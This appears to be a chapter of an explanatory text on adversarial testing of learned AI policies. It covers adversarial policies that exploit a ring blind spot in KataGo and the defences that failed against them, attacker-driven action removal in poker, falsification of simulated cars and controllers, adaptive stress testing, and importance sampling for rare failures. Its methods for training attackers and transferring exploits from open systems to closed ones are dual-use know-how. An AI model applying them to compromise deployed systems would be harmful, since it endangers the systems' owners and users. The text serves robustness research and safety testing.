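In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, *v* is 0, because a player who picks each move a third of the time breaks even on average against anyone. Suppose a policy plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response is to play paper every time, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so the policy's exploitability is 0.25 per round. A policy that always plays rock has an exploitability of 1. Against an opponent who picks moves at random, every policy breaks even on average, and the scores from a million such rounds contain no information about exploitability. An attacker would instead look at which moves the policy makes.

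In a small game, a program can compute a best response exactly. Once the policy π is fixed, its choices act like chance, so the opponent faces an MDP. If both players can see the whole position, the program works backwards from the end of the game. It averages over the policy's choices on the policy's turns and takes the option that is worst for the policy on the opponent's turns.

Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, far too many to compute an exact best response. Researchers instead train an attacker and measure how well it does. The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) mentions one such method, ISMCTS-BR, which uses a computationally intensive tree search to learn an approximate best response to a given agent. A trained attacker gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because an exact best response would do at least as well and may do much better. If the attacker fails,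 the policy may be robust or the attacker may be poor.

### Training an attacker against KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board, usually 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. KataGo, written by David Wu, is the strongest open-source Go program. It learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves for a position and estimates each player's chance of winning. A tree search then explores sequences of moves and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. The number of "visits" measures how much KataGo searches before each move.

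Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker had no access to the weights of KataGo's network, but it could run the network on any position. During its search, it predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo's network, where a normal Go program would use its own. The researchers trained the attacker only on its own moves so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than copy it.

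The attacker started with a random network, which would lose every game against a strong opponent and learn slowly. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained it against early versions of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, they moved it to a later version or gave KataGo more search.

Wang and colleagues' first successful attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. To block this, they forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games.

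Repeating the training against the patched program produced a different attack, which also worked on the unpatched one. The new attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than any human. If the players take Black equally often, the value of the game is a 50% win rate, so KataGo's exploitability at this setting was at least 47 percentage points. More search helped, but at ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

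Training this attacker took the equivalent of about 2,223 days on a single V100 graphics processor, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to amateurs. Such cycles are normal in rock-paper-scissors, but researchers had argued that they should fade in games like Go as players improve.

### A blind spot for rings of stones

A player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker builds a group and lures KataGo into surrounding it with a chain of stones that closes into a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates KataGo's chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture.

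The likely cause is a shortage of examples. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explains that rules of thumb for judging whether a group is safe work for ordinary shapes but fail for a group that loops back on itself. Such groups are rare in games that KataGo plays against itself. *Go has been un-solved* suggests, with a little over 70% confidence, that the network learned a simple way to count a group's empty neighbours. That method would be right in more than 99.9% of cases, so training would provide little pressure to replace it.

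Self-play did not protect KataGo from such attacks, even though its opponent always played to win. Idealised versions of self-play converge to a policy that nobody can exploit, but KataGo's training opponent shared its misjudgement of rings and had no reason to aim for them. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

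People can learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help. *Human games*, a collection of game records, lists 14 wins in 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, an online Go server. In the remaining game, Pelrine captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

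A conventional match shows how unusual that is. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, faced KataGo with a two-stone advantage, which 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) estimates was worth about 17 points. He lost the first game badly and won the other two, as 강's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026) reports.

### Three defences

The obvious remedy for a known attack is to train against it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested two ways of doing this and a change of network design, then trained new attackers against each defended program. The table shows some of their results alongside those of the original attack.

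| Defended program | Attacker | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo from 2022, no defence | Original ring attacker | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo from December 2023, trained on known attack positions | New "gift" attacker | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo from May 2024, trained on more such positions | New ring attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
| Program after nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
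| Program after nine rounds of attack and defence | Fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Program after nine rounds of attack and defence | Same fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Program with a transformer network | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo's developers had begun the first defence themselves. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of KataGo's training games from hand-written positions with a ring attack under way, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. This worked against the original attacker. Wang and colleagues found that the attacker won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023, even though KataGo used only 32 visits.

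The "gift" attacker beat the December 2023 version with a new trick, after training with 6% of the compute used to train that version. It sets up a position in which KataGo gives away two stones and needs to take one back, but Go's rule against repeating an earlier board position blocks the recapture. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about these experiments, KataGo's developer explains that the same shape is common and harmless in ordinary games, where the rule almost never matters. The network's estimates for these positions stay the same when the repetition rule changes. The trap is only two or three moves deep, so extra search reveals it more easily than it reveals a ring.

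Rings also still worked. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports another new attacker that beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. The developers added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues then trained the attacker that used a larger, longer ring to win 56% of games against the May version.

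The second defence alternated between training a defender and training an attacker for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. A new attacker then trained against the improved defender. With at least 16 visits, each defender usually beat every attacker from earlier rounds, and at 256 visits it won more than 95% of games against the attacker it had just trained against.

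The final defender was still vulnerable to new attacks. A fresh attacker that had never played the intermediate defenders reached its 81% win rate with less than 5% of the defender's training compute. It too found a form of the ring attack, but the attack worked only when the defender searched little, and its win rate dropped to 4% when the defender searched more. The attacker from the last round, which had used 26% of the defender's training compute, remained dangerous at far higher levels of search.

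Nine rounds cover few of the possible attacks. KataGo's developer points out that rings differ in size, the state of the group inside, how many empty points each group has, and much else, so the number of combinations is enormous. Once an attacker finds one that works, its training does little to make it search for others. The defender therefore learns about one or two cases per round, and does not generalise from them the way a human beginner would. Attackers also take a lot of compute to train, and over the nine rounds Tseng and colleagues used 18 times as much on attack as on defence.

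The third defence tested whether the network's design caused the weakness. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which most layers combine information only from neighbouring points, which might make a large ring hard to recognise. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It reached professional level but lost 78% of games to a retrained ring attacker. Even the original attacker, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits.

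Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that mixes the two designs. They took 24 openings that already contained a ring and played each 30 times against the original attacker. The attacker beat their convolutional network in 70% of games and the mixed network in 24%. The mixed network is better at recognising rings, but the attacker had not trained against it, and KataGo's early defence had looked perfect under the same kind of test.

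### KataGo after 2024

These attacks date from 2022 to 2024, and KataGo has improved since. Wu says in the Go Magic interview that it now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, thanks to more examples in training. But he considers the underlying problem "still unsolved", because the examples can always miss some unusual combination of ring and surroundings.

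KataGo's news page announces stronger networks in March and April 2026 but does not mention rings. *Transformers are here*, by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that KataGo has also released transformer networks. Nobody appears to have published an attacker trained against any of these networks, so their exploitability is unknown. In August 2026 the Chinese champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can still beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing badly, even after giving the programs a nine-stone head start (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). He described the method but did not say which version of a program it had beaten.

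### Removing options at random and on purpose

An environment can also hurt a policy by taking away its options, as when a closed door leaves a robot with one route. Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, compares removing actions at random with letting a trained attacker remove them. The tests use Leduc, a small poker game with six cards, and larger versions with up to 40 cards. The attacker sees the victim's situation, including its private card, and may remove one legal action before the victim chooses. The victim keeps learning throughout.

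| Situations the victim can face | Average reward per hand, nothing removed | Random removal | Targeted removal | Targeted ÷ random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 | −0.10 | −1.17 | −2.57 | 2.2 |
| 389 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −2.74 | 4.6 |
| 1,496 | −0.18 | −0.68 | −3.19 | 4.7 |
| 5,531 | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 | 4.8 |

The data support a large advantage for targeting in all four games, but not a general rule that this advantage grows with the size of the game, as Kujur concludes. Nearly all the growth happens between the two smallest games, mostly because random removal does about half as much harm in the second. Kujur's ratios also compare total losses, which include what the victim loses when nobody interferes. Subtracting that loss gives ratios of about 2.3, 5.8, 6.0 and 5.4, which do not rise steadily.

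The advantage itself has a simple explanation. Forcing the victim to take a worse action in situation *h* costs it roughly

ρ(*h*) × δ(*h*),

where ρ(*h*) is the probability of reaching *h* and δ(*h*) is the difference in value between the best action and the forced one. Random removal spreads its effect over many situations where this product is small, while a targeted attacker looks for the largest products. In a control experiment on the smallest Leduc game, both kinds of removal affected about 65 situations. The victim lost 2.32 per hand under targeted removal and 1.03 under random removal.

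The poker results also show why a trained attacker gives only a lower bound on the harm possible. In Kuhn poker, an even smaller game with three cards, Kujur limited how many of the victim's six situations the attacker could affect. With a limit of four, the victim's average reward was −0.41 under random removal and −0.28 against the trained attacker. A best response would have done at least as much harm as random removal, so the training had missed a better attack.

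The poker victim could keep learning during the attack, unlike the frozen KataGo in the Go experiments, and this affects the size of its losses. In Leduc, the victim lost 0.58 per hand when Kujur applied targeted removal only after normal training, and 2.65 when it continued learning under the removals against an opponent that was also learning. Practising with random removals offered little protection. One version reduced the loss from 2.45 to 1.82, and another left it at 2.64.

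### How much access an attacker needs

The Go attacks arguably required conditions that a real attacker seldom has. Wang and colleagues could query KataGo's network as often as they liked, and KataGo never changed while they trained against it. The owner of a delivery robot can keep its policy secret, limit how often strangers interact with the robot, and update the policy regularly.

Secrecy helps less if similar systems share a weakness. The original ring attacker had trained only against KataGo and predicted its opponents' replies by assuming they were KataGo. It still won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but a person who understood the attack could adapt it. Pelrine beat Leela Zero in six of nine games at 4,096 visits, and other players have used the attack against several more programs, including the closed-source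 FineArt. An attacker can therefore do the lengthy search for a weakness on a system that is open to study and use the result on one that isn't. Someone who wants to trap a delivery robot could buy the same model and practice on it in a warehouse.

Updates force the attacker to retrain. After KataGo's first defence had stopped the original attacker, Wang and colleagues trained the attacker for another 1,155 processor-days, about half as long as its original training. The attacker then won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring. They think far more defensive training of this kind could plausibly make exploiting KataGo take too much computation to be practical. Tseng and colleagues suggest a defence that updates the program while an attacker is still looking for a weakness, but they did not test one.

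The reply is strongest when the attacker has no copy of the system or anything like it, gets only a few attempts, and is exposed by a failed one. Such an attacker cannot run the millions of trials that training may take, and must hope that an attack developed elsewhere will work on this system. An engineer who relies on this assumes a limit on the attacker's resources, much as Kumar and colleagues assume a limit on the size of perturbations. Knowing who has access to the system and what they risk by failing might justify that assumption.

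## Searching for environment behaviour that breaks a policy

Wang and colleagues trained an attacker to beat somebody else's program. Engineers can run a similar search against their own policy before they release it, usually in a simulator, where a crash does no harm. This is called falsification, and its aim is to find environment behaviour that makes the system violate its specification. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes falsification as effective at finding bugs but weaker than verification. A single counterexample shows that the simulated system violates its specification, but a search that finds none is much harder to interpret.

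### Scoring a near miss

A test that checks only for crashes gives the same result whether a robot passes one centimetre from a wall or stays in the middle of the corridor. A search needs to distinguish these runs, because the near miss suggests where to look for a crash.

Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, makes this possible. It extends LTL to quantities such as speed and distance, and its operators can have time limits. G[0,20] means "at every moment from 0 to 20 seconds" and F[0,20] means "at some moment from 0 to 20 seconds". A formula also has a robustness value, which measures by how much a trajectory meets it (positive) or violates it (negative). Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, use the standard rules:

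| Formula | Robustness value |
|---|---|
| speed ≤ 120, at one moment | 120 − speed |
| not A | minus the value of A |
| A and B | the smaller of the two values |
| always A, within a time window | the smallest value of A in the window |
| eventually A, within a time window | the largest value of A in the window |

"Always A" takes the value of A at its worst moment, because a single failure of A makes it false, while "eventually A" takes the value at the best moment, because A only has to hold once.

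The rules also work for nested formulas. ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that test and verify computer-controlled physical systems, has a benchmark in which five cars follow one another. One specification requires that, from every moment in the first 70 seconds, the gap between the fourth and fifth cars reach at least 15 within the next 30 seconds. To score a run, a program finds the largest gap in each of these 30-second stretches, subtracts 15, and takes the smallest result. If the gap never exceeds 12 between seconds 40 and 70, the score is −3 or lower and the run violates the specification.

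### Making a car break its speed limit

Falsification then becomes the optimisation problem of finding the input with the lowest robustness value. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues explain this using a simulated car with an automatic gearbox. The gearbox controller represents the policy, and the driver's use of the throttle and brake represents the environment's behaviour. The specification is G[0,20](speed ≤ 120), so the robustness value is 120 minus the highest speed in the first 20 seconds.

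The search tool describes 50 seconds of driving with ten numbers. Seven are throttle settings between 0 and 100, and three are brake settings between 0 and 325. The settings are evenly spaced in time, and the simulator draws a smooth curve between them. The tool proposes ten numbers, simulates the drive, computes the robustness value and uses that value to propose the next ten. It stops when the value falls below zero or when it has reached its limit on simulations.

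One input has full throttle at the first three settings, no throttle after that and no braking. The third setting comes at about 17 seconds, so the driver is already easing off when the 20 seconds end. The car's top speed within that time is about 119.6, which gives a value of about +0.4. The car passes 120 shortly afterwards, when the specification no longer applies. With full throttle throughout, the car reaches about 120.2 at 20 seconds, which gives a value of about −0.2, so this input is a counterexample.

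If the tool learned only whether each run passed or failed, it could not distinguish the run that peaked at 119.6 from one in which the car never moved, whose value is 120. Until it found a failure, it would have no reason to prefer one untried input to another. In the competition, random sampling found no counterexample in ten attempts of 1,500 simulations each. By the formula for clean records, 15,000 passes give 95% confidence that no more than about 0.02% of random inputs break the limit. Yet an input that random sampling rarely produces can be an obvious one to try, and many drivers would start with full throttle.

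Some robustness values are hardly more informative than pass or fail. Another specification for the same car requires it to stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. The gear can only be a whole number, so the robustness value stays at fixed levels, such as 0.5, while the throttle and brake settings change. A search then can't use the value to determine which change would help.

### Choosing the next input

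The minimum and maximum in the scoring rules create kinks in the score, and the tool often has no access to the simulator's internals, so it can't simply follow the gradient to lower scores. The main search methods differ in how they use earlier results.

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores of the inputs tried so far. The model predicts the score of each untried input and how uncertain that prediction is. The tool then tries inputs where the prediction is low or very uncertain.

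Other tools build a surrogate, a fast approximation of the simulator, and search that instead. Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, train a neural network or a decision tree on simulated runs and search it for violations. Because the surrogate is approximate, a violation found in it may be spurious. In the neural-network version, the tool replays each violation on the original system and excludes spurious ones from further search. The approach suits systems that take hours to simulate once.

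Tree search can help when a formula combines quantities on different scales. Suppose a specification limits both speed and engine revolutions, and a run stays within these limits by 10 and 300 respectively. The value of "and" is the smaller margin, 10. If the margin on revolutions shrinks from 300 to 50, the value is still 10, so it doesn't reflect that the run is closer to a violation. A tool called ForeSee treats the parts of the formula as branches of a tree, tries to violate different parts, and spends more simulations on those that look promising.

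A reinforcement learner can also act as the driver, choosing inputs during the drive and earning rewards for behaviour that contributes to a violation. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) compare these methods in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*. The table shows their results for the speed limit when the throttle and brake may jump to new settings every five seconds.

| Method | Successful runs out of 10 | Average simulations in successful runs |
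|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 | – |
| Surrogate model (ARIsTEO) | 0 | – |
| Bayesian optimisation | 5 | 1,132 |
| Tree search | 8 | 473 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10 | 31 |
| Language model (GPT-5) | 10 | 1 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Bayesian optimisation, because that tool had a total of 1,500 simulations for all the car's specifications. The ranking also changes between specifications. For one about fourth gear, the language model needed 161 simulations on average, while random sampling needed only 48. Khandait and colleagues conclude that no tool has a definitive advantage.

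### What a language model knows about cars

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues built LLM-Falsifier, a different tool that uses a language model, and tested it on 21 specifications from the 2025 competition, with ten runs for each. The competing tools could use up to 1,500 simulations per run, but LLM-Falsifier stopped at 100 to save money. The ranking was by number of successful runs, then by average number of simulations. LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 of the 21 specifications, including two ties. On six of them, it found a counterexample with its first simulation in every run.

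The language model's prompt contains the formula and the names of the inputs and outputs. From "throttle", "brake" and "speed", the model can work out that full throttle and no braking make the car go fastest. A purely numerical optimiser could hardly do the same, because it has no information before its first simulation. When the researchers gave a smaller model only numbered inputs and scores, it needed 25.2 simulations on average to break the speed limit and failed in one run out of ten. With the formula and the names, it succeeded every time and needed 1.4 simulations on average.

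Feedback helped with harder formulas. One requires the speed to stay at or below 35 for the first four seconds if the engine stays at or below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds. When the prompt contained only numbers, the smaller model succeeded in seven of ten runs, after 42.6 simulations on average. When the prompt also included the formula, the names, how the outputs changed over time and the moment that determined the score, the model succeeded in all ten runs, after an average of 9.7 simulations.

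Much of LLM-Falsifier's advantage therefore comes from knowledge about the system. The benchmarks have been public for years, so the model's training data may also include discussions of them. LLM-Falsifier does much worse when the names are uninformative. For a neural network that controls the position of a magnet, random sampling found a counterexample in all ten runs, after 39 simulations on average, while LLM-Falsifier found one in only one run. It never found one for four other specifications, two of them about gears, though it might have with a limit above 100 simulations. It also took about 82 seconds per iteration on the car benchmark, so it is most useful when each simulation takes a long time.

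### Simple mazes that defeat good agents

A search can also vary the situation a policy starts in. Ruderman, Everett and colleagues searched over maze layouts in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* (2019). Their agents had to find a goal in a program-generated 3D maze, seen from a first-person view. Reinforcement learning agents had recently reached human-level average performance on this task.

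The researchers optimised the layout to find mazes in which the agents failed to reach the goal, some of them surprisingly simple. An agent can fail in these mazes and still have a high average if the generator rarely produces them. Other agents, even ones with very different architectures, failed in the same mazes, much as the ring attack on KataGo worked against other Go programs. This suggests that the agents' training had left them with a common weakness.

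Engineers can run this kind of search on other learned policies with Gimitest. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (*Gimitest*, 2026) built the tool because they found no mature one that covered the different kinds of test. It lets engineers change the simulator between runs, for example by giving a landing spacecraft less fuel or a higher starting altitude. Engineers can also use the failures they find as training data.

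### When the search finds nothing

*ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) includes a steam condenser whose pressure must stay within a narrow range for five seconds. Five methods found no violation in any run. A sixth, FReaK, found one in each of its ten runs, after 45 simulations on average. FReaK builds a surrogate model of the system that is simple enough for a solver to compute the model's worst trajectory. An engineer who had only the other five methods might have concluded that the condenser was safe.

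When a guided search finds no failure, the engineer cannot even apply the statistical limit from a clean record, because the search chooses each input based on earlier results, so its trials are not independent. A thousand guided simulations may well be more reassuring than a thousand random ones, but the engineer cannot calculate a failure probability from the guided ones.

A search can prove that no counterexample exists if it covers every input. One ARCH-COMP tool allows three throttle settings and two brake settings at two-second intervals. The first 20 seconds then involve 11 choices with six options each, giving 6¹¹, or about 363 million, possible inputs. Testing them all at one simulation per second would take more than 11 years, and if the throttle options were 0, 50 and 100, the result would not cover a setting of 75.

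For continuous inputs, the engineer needs a bound on how quickly the score can change. Suppose the driver holds the throttle at one setting throughout each run, and the engineer knows that changing the setting by 1 changes the peak speed by at most 2. A run that stays 40 below the speed limit then rules out a violation at every setting within 20 of the one tested. A run that stays 0.4 below the limit covers only settings within 0.2. Runs that together cover every setting would prove the car safe. But with ten inputs, testing every combination of even five values for each takes almost ten million runs, and the bound on the rate of change has to come from knowledge of the system.

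A weaker kind of bound limits the share of inputs that violate the specification. Part-X, a tool in the competition, divides the inputs into regions, fits a statistical model to each and computes a 95% interval for that share. For one specification about the following cars, it found no counterexample and computed an interval with both ends at zero. Two other tools each found confirmed counterexamples in eight of their ten runs. These results could be consistent if violations are extremely rare among the inputs, but an adversary needs only one such input to violate the specification.

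Some of the intervals are wrong. For a specification about second gear, Part-X again gave an interval with both ends at zero, although it had found a counterexample in every run. Random sampling needed 74 simulations on average to find one, so roughly one input in 74 violates the specification. Khandait and colleagues do not analyse these intervals in depth in their 2026 report. An engineer relying on such an interval should check that the statistical model behind it fits the system.

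An unsuccessful search also covers only the inputs its format allows. With smooth throttle and brake curves, Part-X found no violation of the specification about first gear. When the settings could jump every five seconds, it found a violation in every run and estimated that between 22% and 59% of inputs violated the specification. The engineer had left these jumps out of the first search, just as the forklift was missing from the delivery game.

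### Failures that exist only in the simulator

A counterexample proves that the policy fails in the simulator, which may differ from the real system. The car that reached 120.2 exceeded its limit by less than 0.2%. If the simulator overestimates speed by that much, the real car stays within the limit.

The search tool can also introduce errors. *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* says that the first independent validation of the competition's counterexamples uncovered several problems. In 2026 the validator did not confirm some results from a tool that checks the simulated system only at separate moments and can miss what happens in between. The validator can be wrong too. In 2025 it rejected several counterexamples for the magnet controller that people then inspected and found to be correct.

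Replaying an input in the same simulator catches mistakes in the search tool but not in the simulator. An engineer can try the input on the real system if that is safe, as it may be for a car on a test track. If it isn't safe, the engineer can keep searching for a larger violation, which a small modelling error is less likely to explain. A false counterexample can still be useful because it shows where the simulator needs work.

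Real failures that the simulator cannot produce are a more serious problem, because no search will find them. The usual remedy is to make the simulated environment richer. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), for example, proposes more realistic models of sensors and pedestrians as future work. But giving the simulated environment more freedom also makes the search more often find failures that would almost never happen in reality.

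### Looking for the most likely failure

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that a search can almost always find some failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into our lane too late for any driver to avoid a collision, but such a counterexample gives the engineer little to fix.

Their method, adaptive stress testing, therefore looks for the most likely failure. The engineer supplies a probability model of the disturbances, such as gusts of wind or the movements of other aircraft. If *p*(*x*ₜ) is the probability density of the disturbance at step *t*, the search tries to maximise

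log *p*(*x*₀) + log *p*(*x*₁) + … + log *p*(*x*ₜ₋₁)

over sequences of *t* disturbances that end in a failure. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the densities.

Suppose a drone leaves its corridor if the gusts over ten seconds add up to 10 standard deviations, and each second's gust follows an independent normal distribution. A gust of *z* standard deviations lowers the log-likelihood of the sequence by *z*²/2 compared with calm air. One gust of 10 standard deviations therefore lowers it by 50, while ten gusts of 1 standard deviation lower it by only 5. The ten moderate gusts are e⁴⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁹, times as likely. Adaptive stress testing would report this sequence, which the drone's designers would want to know about.

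The method usually finds such sequences by reinforcement learning. In *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) reward the learner with log *p*(*x*ₜ) at each step, and add a reward for getting closer to a failure and a bonus for reaching one. The learner does not need access to the internals of the system under test.

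Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it. They searched simulated encounters for the most likely near collisions and reported them to the developers. Lipkis and Agogino later tested a version for small drones. Their trained search policy, which controlled the aircraft's turns, climbs and acceleration, produced a near collision in 97% of its attempts. This rate measures how well the search had learned to cause failures, not how often they would occur in ordinary flight.

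In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) found more failures, and more likely ones, with adaptive stress testing than with the baseline methods they tried. In the study of autonomous vehicles, deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures than tree search did, and did so more efficiently. Neither result shows that the search found the most likely failure. Even if it did, the likelihood of that one sequence would not be the overall probability of failure, because many other sequences may also end in failure.

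Another way to filter out unavoidable failures is to compare two systems. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and its predecessor side by side and searched for encounters in which only the new system failed. If the old system avoided a collision, the encounter was survivable, so the new system's failure deserves attention. The comparison can miss weaknesses that both systems have, so it is better suited to checking an update than to establishing that a system is safe.

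A low probability justifies ignoring a failure only if nobody will cause it deliberately. A model of ordinary Go games would have given the ring attack an extremely low probability, so a search that favoured likely moves might have missed it. An engineer who expects an adversary should drop the probabilities from the search's score and limit the search only by what the adversary can do.

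## Estimating how often rare failures occur

Plain sampling can estimate how often failures will happen in use, which a search cannot do, even if it finds the most likely failure. But if each trial fails with probability *p*, an engineer needs about 3/*p* trials to be fairly sure of seeing even one failure. Importance sampling is a compromise in which the engineer tests mostly where failures are likely, as in a search, and then weights the results to account for how likely those conditions are in use.

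### Testing the dangerous cases more often

Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that a condition *x* occurs in real use, and *Q*(*x*) the probability that the engineer tests it. For continuous conditions, such as a starting speed, *P* and *Q* are probability densities. Each test gets the weight *w*(*x*) = *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*), which is small for conditions that the engineer tests more often than they occur. After *n* tests, the estimated failure rate is

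(1/*n*) × [*w*(*x*₁)*c*₁ + *w*(*x*₂)*c*₂ + … + *w*(*x*ₙ)*c*ₙ],

where *c*ᵢ is 1 if test *i* failed and 0 if it did not.

On the delivery robot's short route, the door closes on one trip in 1,000, and one closure in 100 ends in a crash. Suppose the engineer closes the door on half of 10,000 simulated trips.

| Door | Share of real trips | Share of tests | Weight | Expected crashes in 10,000 tests |
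|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 50 |
| Open | 0.999 | 0.5 | 1.998 | 0 |

With 50 crashes, the estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.00001, which is the true rate. Its standard error is about 14% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about five million trips for the same precision.

The estimate is unbiased, which means it is right on average over many repetitions of the whole test. If *f*(*x*) is the probability of failure in condition *x*, that condition contributes *Q*(*x*) × [*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)] × *f*(*x*) on average, and *Q*(*x*) cancels to leave *P*(*x*)*f*(*x*), its share of the real failure rate. This works only if *Q*(*x*) is above zero, so every condition that occurs in real use and can lead to a failure must have some chance of being in the test.

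Suppose the robot also slips and crashes on one open-door trip in 50,000, which raises the true rate to 0.00003. An engineer who closes the door in every test will never see a slip, and the estimate will settle at 0.00001 however many tests they run. Closing the door in half the tests makes the estimate unbiased again, but most engineers who ran this test would still get a number that is too low, because 5,000 open-door trips have a 90% chance of including no slip. Without a slip, the estimate is still about 0.00001. If one slip occurs, its weight of 1.998 pushes the estimate to about 0.00021, seven times the true rate.

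The weights also depend on *P*, which has to come from outside the test. If the door really closes on one trip in 100, the crash rate from closures is ten times the estimate, and the simulator's results would not show the error.

### A humanoid that falls once in 110,000 episodes

For a learned policy, the hard part is knowing which conditions to test more often. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, found a way to learn this even when the policy hardly ever fails. In one of their tasks, a simulated humanoid starts each episode in a random standing pose and fails if it falls. They trained five agents for just under 300,000 episodes each, and the median agent then fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A 95% chance of seeing at least one fall would require about 330,000 random episodes, more than each agent was trained for.

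Predicting falls from the starting pose would show where to test, but the finished agent falls too rarely to provide much data for learning to do so. Uesato and colleagues therefore used records from training, when weaker versions of the agent fell more often, so they needed no new episodes. They trained a neural network to predict the probability of a fall from the starting pose, how far training had progressed, and how much random noise the agent was adding to its actions. Because a fall is a yes-or-no event, this predicted probability takes the place of a robustness value.

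The search for a failure drew 10,000 starting poses, ran the humanoid agent only from the pose with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent fell. The median number of episodes was 33 instead of 110,000. The expected search time dropped from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. In a driving simulator, where a failure was a collision with a wall, the median dropped from 1,000 episodes to 5. A simpler search, which replayed the starting poses that had caused falls during training, needed a median of 10,000 episodes on the humanoid, and for one agent none of those poses caused a fall when replayed.

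Estimating the rate requires a less extreme choice of poses. Uesato and colleagues prove that the most precise estimate comes from testing each pose in proportion to its real frequency times the square root of its failure probability. If two poses are equally common but one is 100 times as likely to cause a fall, it should get ten times as many tests. Using the predictor's output in place of the unknown failure probability, they needed 15,000 episodes to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, compared with 510,000 for plain sampling. In the driving simulator, the numbers were 750 and 11,000.

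On the humanoid, the reduction is about 34-fold for estimating the failure rate and 3,100-fold for finding a failure. The reduction is smaller for the estimate because it has to include every important kind of failure in the right proportion, while a search can stop after finding one.

Both uses assume that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. The predictor has to rank the poses roughly correctly, but it need not get the final agent's failure rate right, because multiplying all its predictions by the same number changes neither the search nor the estimate. If the final agent fails in a way the weaker versions never did, the predictor may give that failure a low score, and the estimate will usually be too low, as with the slipping robot. Uesato and colleagues could check the assumption because they also ran the humanoid for 20 million plain episodes. An engineer who could run that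 many would not need importance sampling, so in practice the assumption will often go unchecked. As a partial safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running plain sampling alongside, which at most doubles the number of episodes, and trusting it whenever it finds several failures.

The estimates also help in choosing between policies. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training and found that reliability did not improve steadily during training. By the end of the comparison, 36 versions had never failed under plain testing, so it could not distinguish between them. The version chosen with predictor-guided testing was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen with plain testing.

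### Rare replies from language models

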